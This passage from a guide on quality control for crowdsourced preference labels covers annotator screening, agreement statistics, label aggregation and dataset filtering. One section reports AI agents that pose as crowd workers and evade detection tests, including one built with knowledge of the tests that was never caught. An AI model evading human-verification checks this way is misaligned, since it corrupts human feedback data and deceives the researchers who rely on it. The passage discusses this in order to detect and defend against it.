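Zhang, Milli and colleagues combined several of these checks when they built Community Alignment, a public preference dataset from Meta. Its 3,603 annotators lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and made 233,319 comparisons, choosing the best of four chatbot answers in each. A vendor hired them and paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. The instructions told them to follow only their own opinion and to ignore what the company might value. Gold items would not have suited this task, because a sincere preference has no correct answer to check it against.

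The work went in this order.

1. The vendor recruited people with some English. Outside India, the researchers confirmed that they were native speakers of the language they would judge.
2. Each person did ten training tasks, could ask questions, and gave a written reason for every choice. Of the training tasks, 9.4% were attention tests. In one example, the user asked for an essay for a school science project, and three of the four answers were about a cruise, a recipe and a joke.
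3. The project removed anyone who failed two or more attention tests. Auditors rated the reasons from a random sample of over 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality.
4. A group of 500 people from one country and language could start the real work only when it had passed at least 85% of its attention tests and at least 85% of its audited reasons were of medium or high quality.
5. In the collection phase, annotators judged prepared prompts first and then wrote their own. They gave reasons for 28% of their annotations. After further audits, the project removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, copied text or seemed to be using AI.

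The project removed more than 350 people in all, though the researchers say they relied mainly on extra guidance.

The attention tests look weaker than they first appear. If 9.4% of each person's ten tasks were tests, each person saw slightly less than one on average. If the software placed the tests at random, only 24% of people saw two or more, so the rest couldn't have failed two. The 85% rule for groups was also lenient. A random clicker picks the relevant answer a quarter of the time, so a group could pass even if a fifth of its members clicked at random, provided everyone else passed every test.

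The written reasons therefore probably provided most of the quality control, especially as the researchers describe no attention tests during collection. They also describe no repeated items, swapped order for human annotators, or appeals. They didn't compare labels collected with and without the checks, so we can't tell how much the checks improved the dataset.

A speed rule would have made annotators over 55 look slow here for reasons unrelated to their judgement, because they had such difficulty with the software that staff had to help them by video call. The language rule may also have caused trouble, because everyone had to write their reasons in English so that the vendor's managers could audit them, even though two thirds of the comparisons were in other languages. A Brazilian annotator who used a chatbot to translate an honest reason could easily have looked like someone who had let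 the chatbot make the comparison.

### When an AI system answers for the worker

If a worker passes on a chatbot's choices, the project gets labels it could have bought from the chatbot for much less, and the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences as though they were human. Agreement checks can make this worse, because two workers who ask the same chatbot will tend to agree.

An early study of Mechanical Turk workers writing summaries estimated that 30–40% used a language model (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023, as cited in Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 2026). In a follow-up, the researchers asked workers not to use one, but up to 24% still did (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023, as cited in Rilla, Werner and colleagues, *Recognising and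 mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 2026).

These figures are for writing tasks, and the rate of chatbot use for preference labels could be quite different. A worker can judge a two-second robot clip faster than they can ask a chatbot about it, but having a chatbot compare two long answers about tax law saves a lot of reading.

Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers that they believed came from a language model. This isn't a rate of AI use among workers, since it counts researchers and depends on their impressions, and people who had met the problem were probably more likely to reply. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

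A worker can also leave the whole job to an AI agent, which reads the pages and clicks the buttons. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent for surveys and reported that it avoided detection 99.8% of the time. He concluded that a coherent answer is no longer evidence that a human gave it.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey once someone gives it the link. On a managed platform, the agent would also need an account with a believable history. They add that nobody can check the result because Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and they published the reply themselves after a journal rejected it. Their distinction between a person who consults a chatbot and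 an agent that works alone is still useful, because the two leave different traces.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how common such agents are. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, so they knew that these were human. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests, which would have produced a great many false alarms online. The researchers kept the five tests that nearly all the people passed and that simple AI agents often failed. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. Online, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, with five other platforms in between. (Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.)

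A study funded by Prolific found much less. Retraction Watch reports in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that Prolific's own detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The study used participants with high approval ratings, which may explain part of the difference. Westwood points out that outsiders can't test the detector. Mechanical Turk was by far the worst in both studies. However, both measured short surveys, and a long labelling job may attract different people.

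### Scoring workers by what an AI system can't explain

Programs that look for machine-like writing don't work when a worker only clicks "left" or "right". In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a method that needs neither text nor an answer key. It checks whether a worker agrees with other workers in ways that a language model's labels don't explain.

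1. The project has a language model label the pairs, and sorts them into two piles according to whether the model chose left or right.
2. Within a pile, it compares one worker's label with a second worker's label on the same pair. A match adds a point.
3. It then compares the first worker's label with the second worker's label on a different pair from the same pile. A match subtracts a point.
4. It repeats this many times and averages the results, giving each pile a weight according to its size.

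A worker who copies the model gives the same answer for every pair in a pile, so their answers match the second worker's equally often in steps 2 and 3, and their score is about zero. A worker who looks at the pairs will notice some where the model chose badly. If other workers notice them too, their labels match more often on the same pair than on different pairs, and the score is positive.

Suppose the model agrees with a typical worker on 70% of the pairs, but two honest workers agree with each other on only 65%. Ranking workers by plain agreement would then put someone who copies the model ahead of an honest worker. The method instead subtracts the rate at which labels from different pairs match. Among the pairs where the model chose left, honest workers choose left 70% of the time and right 30%, so two honest labels from different pairs match 58% of the time. The honest worker scores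 0.65 − 0.58 = 0.07, and the copier, who always chooses left on these pairs, scores 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. On a longer rating scale, the method first learns from the data which labels tend to occur together on the same pair, and treats those as matches.

The method depends on several assumptions. Each pair needs labels from at least two workers, so the method doesn't suit projects like InstructGPT, where most items are labelled once. The pairs should be of a similar kind, the workers should be reasonably alike, and human judgement must be the project's intended standard. Most importantly, when the pairs are grouped by the model's label, the answers of two honest workers must still be more closely related than a copier's answers are to those of an honest worker or another copier.

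Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this last assumption with five language models. It generally held when the project used the same model as the copiers, but could fail when it used a different one. If the project doesn't know which model workers use, the researchers suggest repeating the calculation with several models and taking each worker's lowest score. Even then, the method is designed for workers who copy or guess on some items and answer honestly on the rest. A guarantee against every kind of cheating would need stronger assumptions, which did not hold in the data.

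The researchers tested the scores on the MultiPref pairs by replacing some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. When one real worker and one cheater were picked at random, the real worker had the higher score 85% of the time on average, compared with 65% when workers were scored by plain agreement. Older methods did well when few of the cheaters copied a model.

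An 85% success rate is high enough for deciding whose work to look at first, but much too low for dismissing people. Some real workers scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had harder items or were also cheating. A worker with unusual opinions will also score low, because few others share them, and those are the opinions that a project like Community Alignment is meant to record. The method may also have become less effective since the test, which used GPT-4 and older or smaller models. As models get better at predicting people's choices, less agreement is left over for the score to measure.

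### What a passed attention check still shows

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed attention checks to catch people who weren't concentrating or had misunderstood. The checks still do this. Someone who chooses the answer about a cruise when the user asked for a science essay probably didn't read the answers, so their other labels are worth checking. But a language model can also pass these checks, so a pass no longer shows that a person read the answers. A project shouldn't cite a high pass rate as evidence that its labels came from people.

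Tests for AI use have to be separate and kept private, and someone has to try them on people known to be human before using them on workers. Six independent experts built agents to beat the tests of Zhang, Walatka and colleagues without knowing what the tests were, and the tests caught all six. A seventh agent, whose designer knew the tests, was never caught. The researchers find it reassuring that this agent cost $6.23 to run and took 22.5 minutes on a survey that paid $1, but labelling work pays better. At Community Alignment's lowest rate, 22.5 minutes earned $10.50.

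These tests may also miss a person who asks a chatbot for its opinion and then clicks the button by hand, which seems the more likely problem in preference labelling. The best defence may be to make cheating less attractive by allowing enough time, paying workers for that time, and keeping the items short. Several researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues recommend something similar, though the survey can't show whether it works.

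### False accusations and appeals

A failed test is stronger evidence of dishonesty on some platforms than on others. If honest people online fail the five tests as often as the 211 people did in person, about 38% of those who failed on Prolific were honest. On Mechanical Turk the figure would be under 4%, because many more people failed there. Even a 2.4% error rate would mean falsely accusing about 86 people in a workforce as large as Community Alignment's.

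Many projects use much weaker evidence than this. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 relied on writing that seemed typical of AI, and 28 on unusually fast work. Only five used detection software, which is also unreliable. Seventeen rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. Some of those workers had surely done nothing wrong. Rilla and colleagues note that people also use language models innocently, to translate instructions or improve their wording. A project can also be right that its data is bad but wrong to blame bots. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an investigation by a researcher named Litman that found that apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English and were answering for the money.

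Withholding pay or blocking an account can cost a worker their income, so it needs stronger evidence than leaving out a doubtful label, which costs the project a few cents or dollars. A reasonable rule is to set doubtful labels aside at once, pay for the time worked, and decide about the worker only after hearing from them. The worker should be told what the complaint is, see the items concerned, and be able to reply to someone who didn't make the accusation. None of the studies discussed here tested an appeals process, so this advice rests more on fairness than on measured results.

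AI tests make appeals harder, because showing a worker the test they failed would reveal it to everyone else. A short live session avoids this problem. The worker judges ten new pairs on a video call and explains each choice aloud. The session quickly shows whether the worker understands the task and has opinions about it, though it can't prove who did the earlier work. Workers in a multilingual project should be able to do the session, and write their reasons, in their own language.

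Appeals against gold results are simpler to judge, and they can expose mistakes in the answer key. If several workers give the same good reason for an answer that was marked wrong, the project should correct the key and reinstate anyone it dismissed because of that item.

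## Measuring agreement and combining several workers' labels

Most items in a project have no answer key, so the only check on a worker's label is another worker's label for the same item. Comparing labels gives a rough idea of how reliable they are, and combining several can produce a better label than a single worker would give. Both depend on assumptions about why workers disagree, and these assumptions often don't hold for preference labels.

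### Agreement and chance

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two workers give the same label. Two people choosing at random between left and right would agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 72% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement we would expect if each worker kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. If both workers choose left and right equally often, P_e is 0.5, and 72% agreement gives a kappa of (0.72 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.44.

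The same 72% agreement gives a much lower kappa when workers choose one answer most of the time. Suppose two workers judge whether answers are safe, and each says "yes" 80% of the time. They would agree on 68% of items by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so kappa would be 0.125. Shuffling which output appears on the left keeps comparisons close to an even split, so this problem mostly affects yes-or-no questions.

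Cohen's kappa compares two people who judged the same items. In a crowd, one worker may share nine pairs with a second worker and none with a third. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of workers and with missing labels:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Researchers can decide how much each disagreement counts. On a five-point scale, for example, a disagreement between "much better" and "slightly better" can count less than a disagreement about which option is better. For a large set of left-or-right labels split evenly between the two, 72% agreement also gives an alpha of 0.44.

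In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, two people labelled the same 23 pairs and agreed on 78.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.658 and an alpha of 0.663. The choice between kappa and alpha makes little difference here. The sample size matters more, because with only 23 pairs, a 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 58% to 90%.

Agreement among crowd workers is often lower. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 chatbot answers, with about five people per answer. Alpha was 0.32 between one worker and the average of the others, and 0.58 between an AI judge and the workers' average. The judge therefore predicted the crowd's view better than a typical worker did. This doesn't mean the judge was right, although the researchers tended to agree with it when they inspected the disagreements.

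### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement would tell us how accurate workers are if three things were true: every worker is equally accurate, all items are equally hard, and workers make their mistakes independently. Two workers agree when both are right or, on a two-option item, when both are wrong. If each is right with probability p, their agreement rate is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Two workers who are each right 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of items. We can also calculate each worker's accuracy p from their agreement rate a, using p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, so 72% agreement implies that each worker is right about 83% of the time.

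This estimate is too high if some items are harder than others. Suppose half the pairs are so obvious that everyone gets them right, and everyone guesses on the other half. Workers are then right 75% of the time and agree 75% of the time, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85% for that level of agreement.

Shared bias causes larger errors. Suppose that in a fifth of the pairs, the worse answer is long and confident and fools 90% of workers, while on the remaining pairs 90% of workers are right. Two workers will agree 82% of the time on both kinds of pair, because the agreement rate is the same whether the 90% are right or wrong. The formula therefore gives an accuracy of 90%, when the true figure is 74%.

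There are signs of such a bias in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of its early assistant. Anthropic's researchers examined cases where a reward model trained on crowd labels chose the wrong answer, and found answers that were well written and seemed helpful but were subtly incorrect. The crowd may have had the same weakness. However, researchers had written the bad answers by hand, and the reward model may instead have failed because these were probably unlike anything in its training data.

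If the workers who provided the training labels also judged the finished system, their judgments would not reveal a bias they share. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that such an evaluation shows only that training has satisfied those workers, and that training rewards the model for exploiting their quirks.

### Agreement rates in well-known projects

The figures below describe the outputs and workers of their time. They come from the 2019 work just mentioned, InstructGPT, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where workers compared summaries of online posts, and *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models.

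| Source | Who is compared | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with each other | Best of four texts | about 60% |
| | Researchers with hired workers | Best of four texts | 38% and 46% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Workers with each other | Better of two summaries | 72% |
| | Researchers with each other | Better of two summaries | 73% |
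| | Workers with researchers | Better of two summaries | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Workers who labelled the training data | Better chatbot answer | 73% |
| | Other workers, hired without a screening test | Better chatbot answer | 77% |
| *RMB* | Students with each other | More helpful answer | 70% |
| | Students with each other | More harmless answer | 86% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because random choices match 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. If the answers are spread evenly, the 2019 researchers' 60% agreement on four options gives a kappa of 0.47, slightly better than the 0.44 given by 72% on two options. The 2019 researchers' agreement with the hired workers is poor, with a kappa of 0.17 for one task and 0.28 for the other. The 2020 project trained its workers more closely, held office hours for them and dismissed the weakest, and its workers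 agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. The tasks also differed, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the training.

Agreement also depends on which pairs workers see. In the summary project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. A project could therefore raise its published agreement rate by picking easier pairs, without its workers getting any better. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%, so discussion could settle many of their disagreements. InstructGPT's unscreened workers agreed with each other more than the screened ones did, which is a reason not to expect too much from screening for agreement.

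The treatment of ties can change the agreement rate even more. MultiPref's experts disagreed with each other on half of their pairs, much more often than the judges in this table. However, MultiPref let them call a tie, while the summary project left out every comparison on which either judge was indifferent. If two judges each call a tie on a random 20% of pairs, and agree 72% of the time when both pick a winner, their overall agreement is 0.64 × 0.72 + 0.04, or 50%. Ties alone could therefore account for the gap, though MultiPref's workers also disagreed for other reasons, discussed below.

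### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine labels is to take the most common one. If each worker is right 75% of the time on two-option items and their mistakes are independent, the majority label is right 84% of the time with three workers and 90% of the time with five.

Majority voting can't remove a bias that the workers share. In the example with the long, confident answers, a majority of five would be right on 99% of the ordinary pairs and 1% of the misleading ones, or 79% overall. Hiring more workers would not raise overall accuracy above 80%.

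A plain vote also gives a careless worker as much influence as a careful one. Suppose one worker who is correct 95% of the time says "left", while two who are correct 70% of the time say "right", so the majority answer is "right". The first worker's label gives odds of 19 to 1 for "left", and the other two labels each give odds of 7 to 3 for "right", or about 5.4 to 1 together. The combined odds for "left" are therefore about 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%. A weighted vote could choose "left", but the project would need to know the workers' accuracies, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as hard to estimate.

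### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene proposed a solution in 1979 that estimates the right answers and the workers' accuracies together, using each to improve the other. In this invented example, five workers have judged eight pairs.

| Worker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | L | R | L | R | L | R | L | R |
| Ben | L | R | L | R | L | R | L | R |
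| Carl | R | R | L | L | L | R | L | L |
| Dina | L | L | L | R | R | R | L | L |
| Eli | L | R | R | R | L | L | L | L |
| Majority | L | R | L | R | L | R | L | L |

To keep the arithmetic short, we give each worker a single accuracy and treat left and right as equally likely beforehand.

1. Start with the majority answers.
2. Score the workers against them. Ana and Ben match 7 of 8, and the others match 6 of 8.
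3. Recalculate the answers from these scores. Being right 7 times in 8 gives Ana and Ben odds of 7 to 1 each, and the others have odds of 3 to 1. On pair 8, "right" has 7 × 7 = 49 in its favour and "left" has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so "right" is now the likelier answer, with a probability of 64%.
4. Score the workers again, counting each answer by its probability. Ana and Ben rise to 95%, and the others fall to 67%. With these scores, the probability of "right" on pair 8 is 98%.
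5. Repeat until the numbers stop changing. Ana and Ben approach 100%, and the others approach 5 out of 8.

The method's answer goes against a three-to-two majority, and it may be correct. But eight pairs are far too few to conclude that anyone is always right, and all we know about Ana and Ben is that they agree. If they had both copied their answers from the same chatbot, the table and the result would be the same.

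The full method replaces the single accuracy with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a worker gives each label for each true answer. This is useful when workers have different habits. Suppose a hesitant worker labels real ties "tie" 90% of the time and "left" 5% of the time. When left is better, the same worker presses "left" 55% of the time and "tie" 40% of the time. A "left" label from this worker is 11 times as likely when left is better as when the pair is a tie, but a "tie" label is only 2.25 times as likely for a real tie as for a pair where left is better.

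Estimating this much detail takes many labels from each worker. With three possible answers, each worker has six numbers to estimate, and a dozen labels are too few. The method also assumes that, given the true answer, workers err independently and each worker's error rates are the same for every item. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop the assumption of constant error rates and let the probability of a reversed label depend on the pair being compared.

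### Crowds judging an agent's behaviour

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, combined crowd workers' labels on clips of simulated robots using the Spectral Meta-Learner, a faster relative of Dawid-Skene. The method codes each answer as +1 or −1 and computes the covariance between workers' answers. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives the set of worker weights that best accounts for the overall pattern. Workers whose answers follow the common pattern get large weights, those who click at random get weights near zero, and those who consistently contradict the rest can get negative weights. The combined label is the sign of the weighted sum of the answers.

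A program simulated 100 random crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15 workers), with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted labels were more accurate than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, mostly by less than 4 percentage points. The gain was larger when the workers in a crowd differed more in accuracy, as expected, since weighting doesn't help when all workers are equally accurate.

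The researchers then trained agents on three robot tasks with labels from a crowd of 15. They picked one crowd in which the weights reduced the error rate by about 4 points, and agents trained on the weighted labels did better on all three tasks than agents trained on majority labels. With a second crowd, where the two methods were about equally accurate, the agents performed similarly. For each comparison, the researchers did ten runs and left out the best two and the worst two.

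The weights can also reveal a minority with a different goal. In one test, 11 simulated workers favored faster forward movement by a hopping robot and 4 favored higher jumps. The two groups had clearly different weights early in the agent's training. Later, the agent had learned to do both at once, so the faster clip was usually also the higher one. The groups then gave the same answers, and the weights no longer separated them. To find out whether workers have different goals, a project therefore has to show them pairs of clips in which those goals conflict.

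The method's main drawback is that every worker must label every pair. With 15 workers, 2,000 pairs would take 30,000 labels. Chhan and colleagues leave sparser labeling and tests with real people for later work.

### More labels per pair or more pairs

A project with money for 6,000 labels can buy one label each for 6,000 pairs, or three each for 2,000. The question of how many labels to collect per item predates RLHF. In *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* (2008), Snow and colleagues examined how many non-expert labels from Mechanical Turk are needed to match an expert's on language tasks.

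*Learning to summarize from human feedback* has a direct measurement for preference labels. Taking the most common of three workers' labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone, researchers included, were right 83% of the time and erred independently, it should have risen to 78%. But suppose instead that 44% of the pairs were obvious and the rest were pure coin tosses. Agreement between two people would also be 72%, and a majority vote would not raise it at all. The measured gain is much closer to the first case, so most of the workers' disagreement with the researchers on these pairs was probably the sort that more labels can fix. (It can't show errors that the researchers shared.)

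The project still gave most pairs to one worker, to collect as many comparisons as possible. This is usually sensible for training a reward model, because the model averages over similar pairs. For example, the model may have to learn that answers with a source tend to be better, when they are better in 60% of pairs. With 600 single labels that are 83% accurate, the labels would favor the answer with a source in about 57% of pairs, which is 3.2 standard errors from an even split. With 200 majority labels that are 92% accurate, they would favor it in about 58%, but that is only 2.4 standard errors from an even split because there are fewer pairs. The single labels therefore give stronger evidence, even though they are noisier.

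Repeated labels make more sense when each pair is expensive to produce, for example with a real robot, or when someone will use the pair to test models and needs its label to be right. A project also needs some repeats to measure agreement. The summary project drew about 10–20% of each worker's questions from a shared pool, which is a reasonable compromise.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also tested how agreement among workers affects a pair's usefulness for training. Using the same summary data, they trained four reward models on 2,000 pairs each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. The model trained on the balanced spread predicted workers' choices best, and the model trained on the low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

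They also compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For how well organised a summary was, the correlation was −0.13 for the low-agreement model, 0.35 for the high-agreement model and 0.54 for the model trained on the spread. For factual consistency, the high-agreement model did best, with 0.75 against 0.35 for the model trained on the spread. Perhaps factual mistakes decide many of the obvious comparisons, while organisation matters in closer ones. The results come from one training set of each kind, so the differences may be partly luck, but they are a reason not to collect only pairs that everyone finds easy.

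### When disagreement isn't error

All of these methods treat one answer as right and the others as mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that this assumption is often wrong for chatbot answers. They examined MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if workers disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

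These percentages alone don't show that workers hold different opinions. If four workers were each right 83% of the time and erred independently, their mistakes would split them on 52% of pairs. Stronger evidence comes from the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which some workers clearly preferred one answer and others clearly preferred the other. Inattention can also cause this, but we expect careful workers to report a strong preference mostly when they have one.

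The main evidence comes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset, which the researchers read to draw up a list of causes. A pair can have several causes, and the table leaves out two rare ones.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
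| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. In another pair, the user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes what such a server is like, while the other shows a command prompt and waits. A worker could prefer either answer in each pair without making a mistake, because the request doesn't say which kind the user wants.

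The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts. If two answers differ in length and two workers disagree, the length may be the reason, or one worker may have skimmed. Three of the researchers separately labelled the causes of disagreement in 50 more pairs from each dataset, and their kappa for agreement with each other was just under 0.6.

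A reward model should give a smaller score difference to a pair that splits the workers than to a pair they agree on. Ordinary reward models didn't, even when the researchers trained them on every worker's label separately instead of on the majority label. The researchers measured how often the score difference was smaller for a randomly chosen diverging pair than for a randomly chosen agreed pair. The ordinary models got 44% to 49%, no better than the 50% expected from guessing. A chatbot trained on such scores learns to satisfy one side as strongly as if all the workers had agreed.

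The researchers' alternative gives each answer an average score and a spread, which is wide if people are likely to disagree about that answer. It recognised diverging pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual choices as well as the ordinary model. A version that predicts how many people would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing but still far from reliable.

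AI judges have the same problem. On MultiPref, the judge from Arena-Hard, a popular chatbot benchmark, named a winner for 74% of the pairs on which annotators diverged and 73% of those on which they agreed. In a second benchmark, the researchers examined the 50 requests that their model rated most divisive. Some chatbots complied and others refused on 21 of these requests, and the benchmark's judge always preferred a chatbot that complied.

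### Training on the strength of agreement

Some recent methods use the level of agreement among workers as information about the pair. ResponseRank, by Kaufmann and colleagues, treats a unanimous vote as a sign of a strong preference and a divided vote as a sign of a weak one. It trains the reward model to rank pairs by preference strength as well as to pick the preferred response in each pair.

Suppose workers are unanimous about pair 1 and split three to one on pair 2. The reward model gives the winner of pair 1 a lead of 2 points and the winner of pair 2 a lead of 1 point. ResponseRank calculates the probability of this order in two steps, using a zero score as the point at which a preference would reverse:

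$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} = 0.67 \times 0.73 = 0.49$$

If the leads were swapped, the probability would be 0.22 and the loss about twice as large. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would be the same in both cases, since each winner is ahead and the leads are still 1 and 2.

In tests on MultiPref, this raised the score on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary method. It also matched the ordinary method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, though not necessarily fewer labels, because it needs several labels per pair. Seven thousand pairs with four labels each require 28,000 labels, whereas 10,000 pairs with one label each require 10,000, and Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test that alternative. Cheaper signals did worse. Workers' response times didn't help, possibly because workers also had to answer other questions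 about each pair, and their own ratings of how strong their preference was added only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. The method uses Dawid-Skene to estimate each worker's reliability and to label each pair with one of three answers (left, right or tie). It drops the ties and trains the chatbot on the remaining pairs, giving more weight to those on which reliable workers agree. On MultiPref, this removes 29% of pairs, whereas dropping the ties from a simple vote, the usual procedure, removes 12%.

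The weight comes from the entropy of the votes, a measure of how evenly they are divided. With equally reliable workers and the basic version of the formula, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split 0.59 and an even split 0.50. One dissenting vote in four therefore removes most of a pair's weight above 0.50, but an evenly split pair that stays in the data still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

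They tested this with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With a Llama model and the MultiPref labels, the full method raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%. The win rate was 45.4% without the weights and 42.5% without the Dawid-Skene step, so most of the gain came from the estimated labels. With a Qwen model, the full method lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. Gains were largest with SimPO, a related training method that had done very badly on the HelpSteer2 labels. Arena-Hard's judge picks winners on disputed pairs as readily as on agreed ones, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether a chatbot handles disagreement well.

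Huang and colleagues' reliability scores only partly allow for the difficulty of the pairs a worker happened to get, although the researchers say they do allow for it. When the other workers are split, the estimated answer is less certain, and a mismatch counts less against anyone. But each worker has one set of error rates for all pairs, so someone who judged mostly poems will look less reliable than someone who judged mostly arithmetic. Workers with very few labels also got some of the lowest scores, which the researchers attribute to lack of data. A careful worker with unusual tastes will look unreliable too, so the scores don't suit a project that hired its workers to represent the public.

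The HelpSteer2 results have another weakness. The released scores don't include worker IDs, so the researchers treated the first label in every list as coming from one worker, the second label as coming from another, and so on. If different people filled the same position on different pairs, the reliability estimated for that position isn't that of any one worker.

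## Filtering the finished dataset

Some wrong labels get past every check during collection. Once collection ends, a team can look for them using the complete set of answers and a reward model trained on those answers. The table lists five filters in the order a team can apply them.

| Filter | What it needs | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| By worker | Several labels per item, or gold items | All labels from workers who look unreliable |
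| By consensus | Several labels per item | Items on which workers disagree |
| By reward model | A model trained on the labels | Labels that contradict the model's scores |
| By two reward models | Two models in training | Labels to which the other model gives a low probability |
| By score gap | A trained reward model | Pairs with nearly equal scores |

The worker filter runs before the consensus filter because one worker who clicks at random can make a good item look disputed. A project like InstructGPT, which has only one label for most items, can't use the consensus filter and needs gold items to judge its workers.

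### Dropping workers until the rest agree

Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, showed Mechanical Turk workers a tweet with a picture and a city tag, and asked how long its author would stay in that city. They collected five labels per tweet and repeated these steps for each batch:

1. Estimate each worker's competence with MACE, a relative of the Dawid-Skene method.
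2. Discard every label from the worker with the lowest score.
3. Recalculate Krippendorff's alpha, and stop once it reaches 0.6.

The final alpha averaged 0.68. This is weak evidence that the labels are good, because the procedure keeps removing people until alpha is high.

Filtering can even make the labels worse. Suppose ten careful workers judge walking robots, and the correct rule puts a normal gait before distance. Six workers misread the instructions and judge by distance, while four judge by gait. The two rules give the same answer on half the pairs and opposite answers on the rest. A competence score based on agreement will usually favour the larger group, so the filter removes correct workers one at a time. If left and right answers are equally common, the results are as follows.

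| Correct workers left | Alpha | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 57% |

The procedure stops at the last row, where agreement is highest and the labels are worst. It's worth checking whether the low-scoring workers agree with each other before deleting them, because agreement would indicate that they are following a different rule rather than clicking at random.

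Yu and colleagues also combined the answers of four language models, and these matched the combined human labels on only 36% of tweets. We would expect 46% by chance, given how often each side used each answer. Either the people or the models must have been wrong about many tweets, and we can't tell which from the people's agreement with each other (an alpha of 0.68). The researchers then sorted the conflicts by cause and discarded the tweets they couldn't settle.

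Filtering out workers also leaves fewer labels for later steps. Yu and colleagues kept an average of 2.5 labels per tweet, about half of those they had collected. If each label had an independent 50% chance of being kept, 19% of tweets would have one label or none. A tweet with a single label can't show disagreement, so it doesn't count toward alpha.

### Dropping items without consensus

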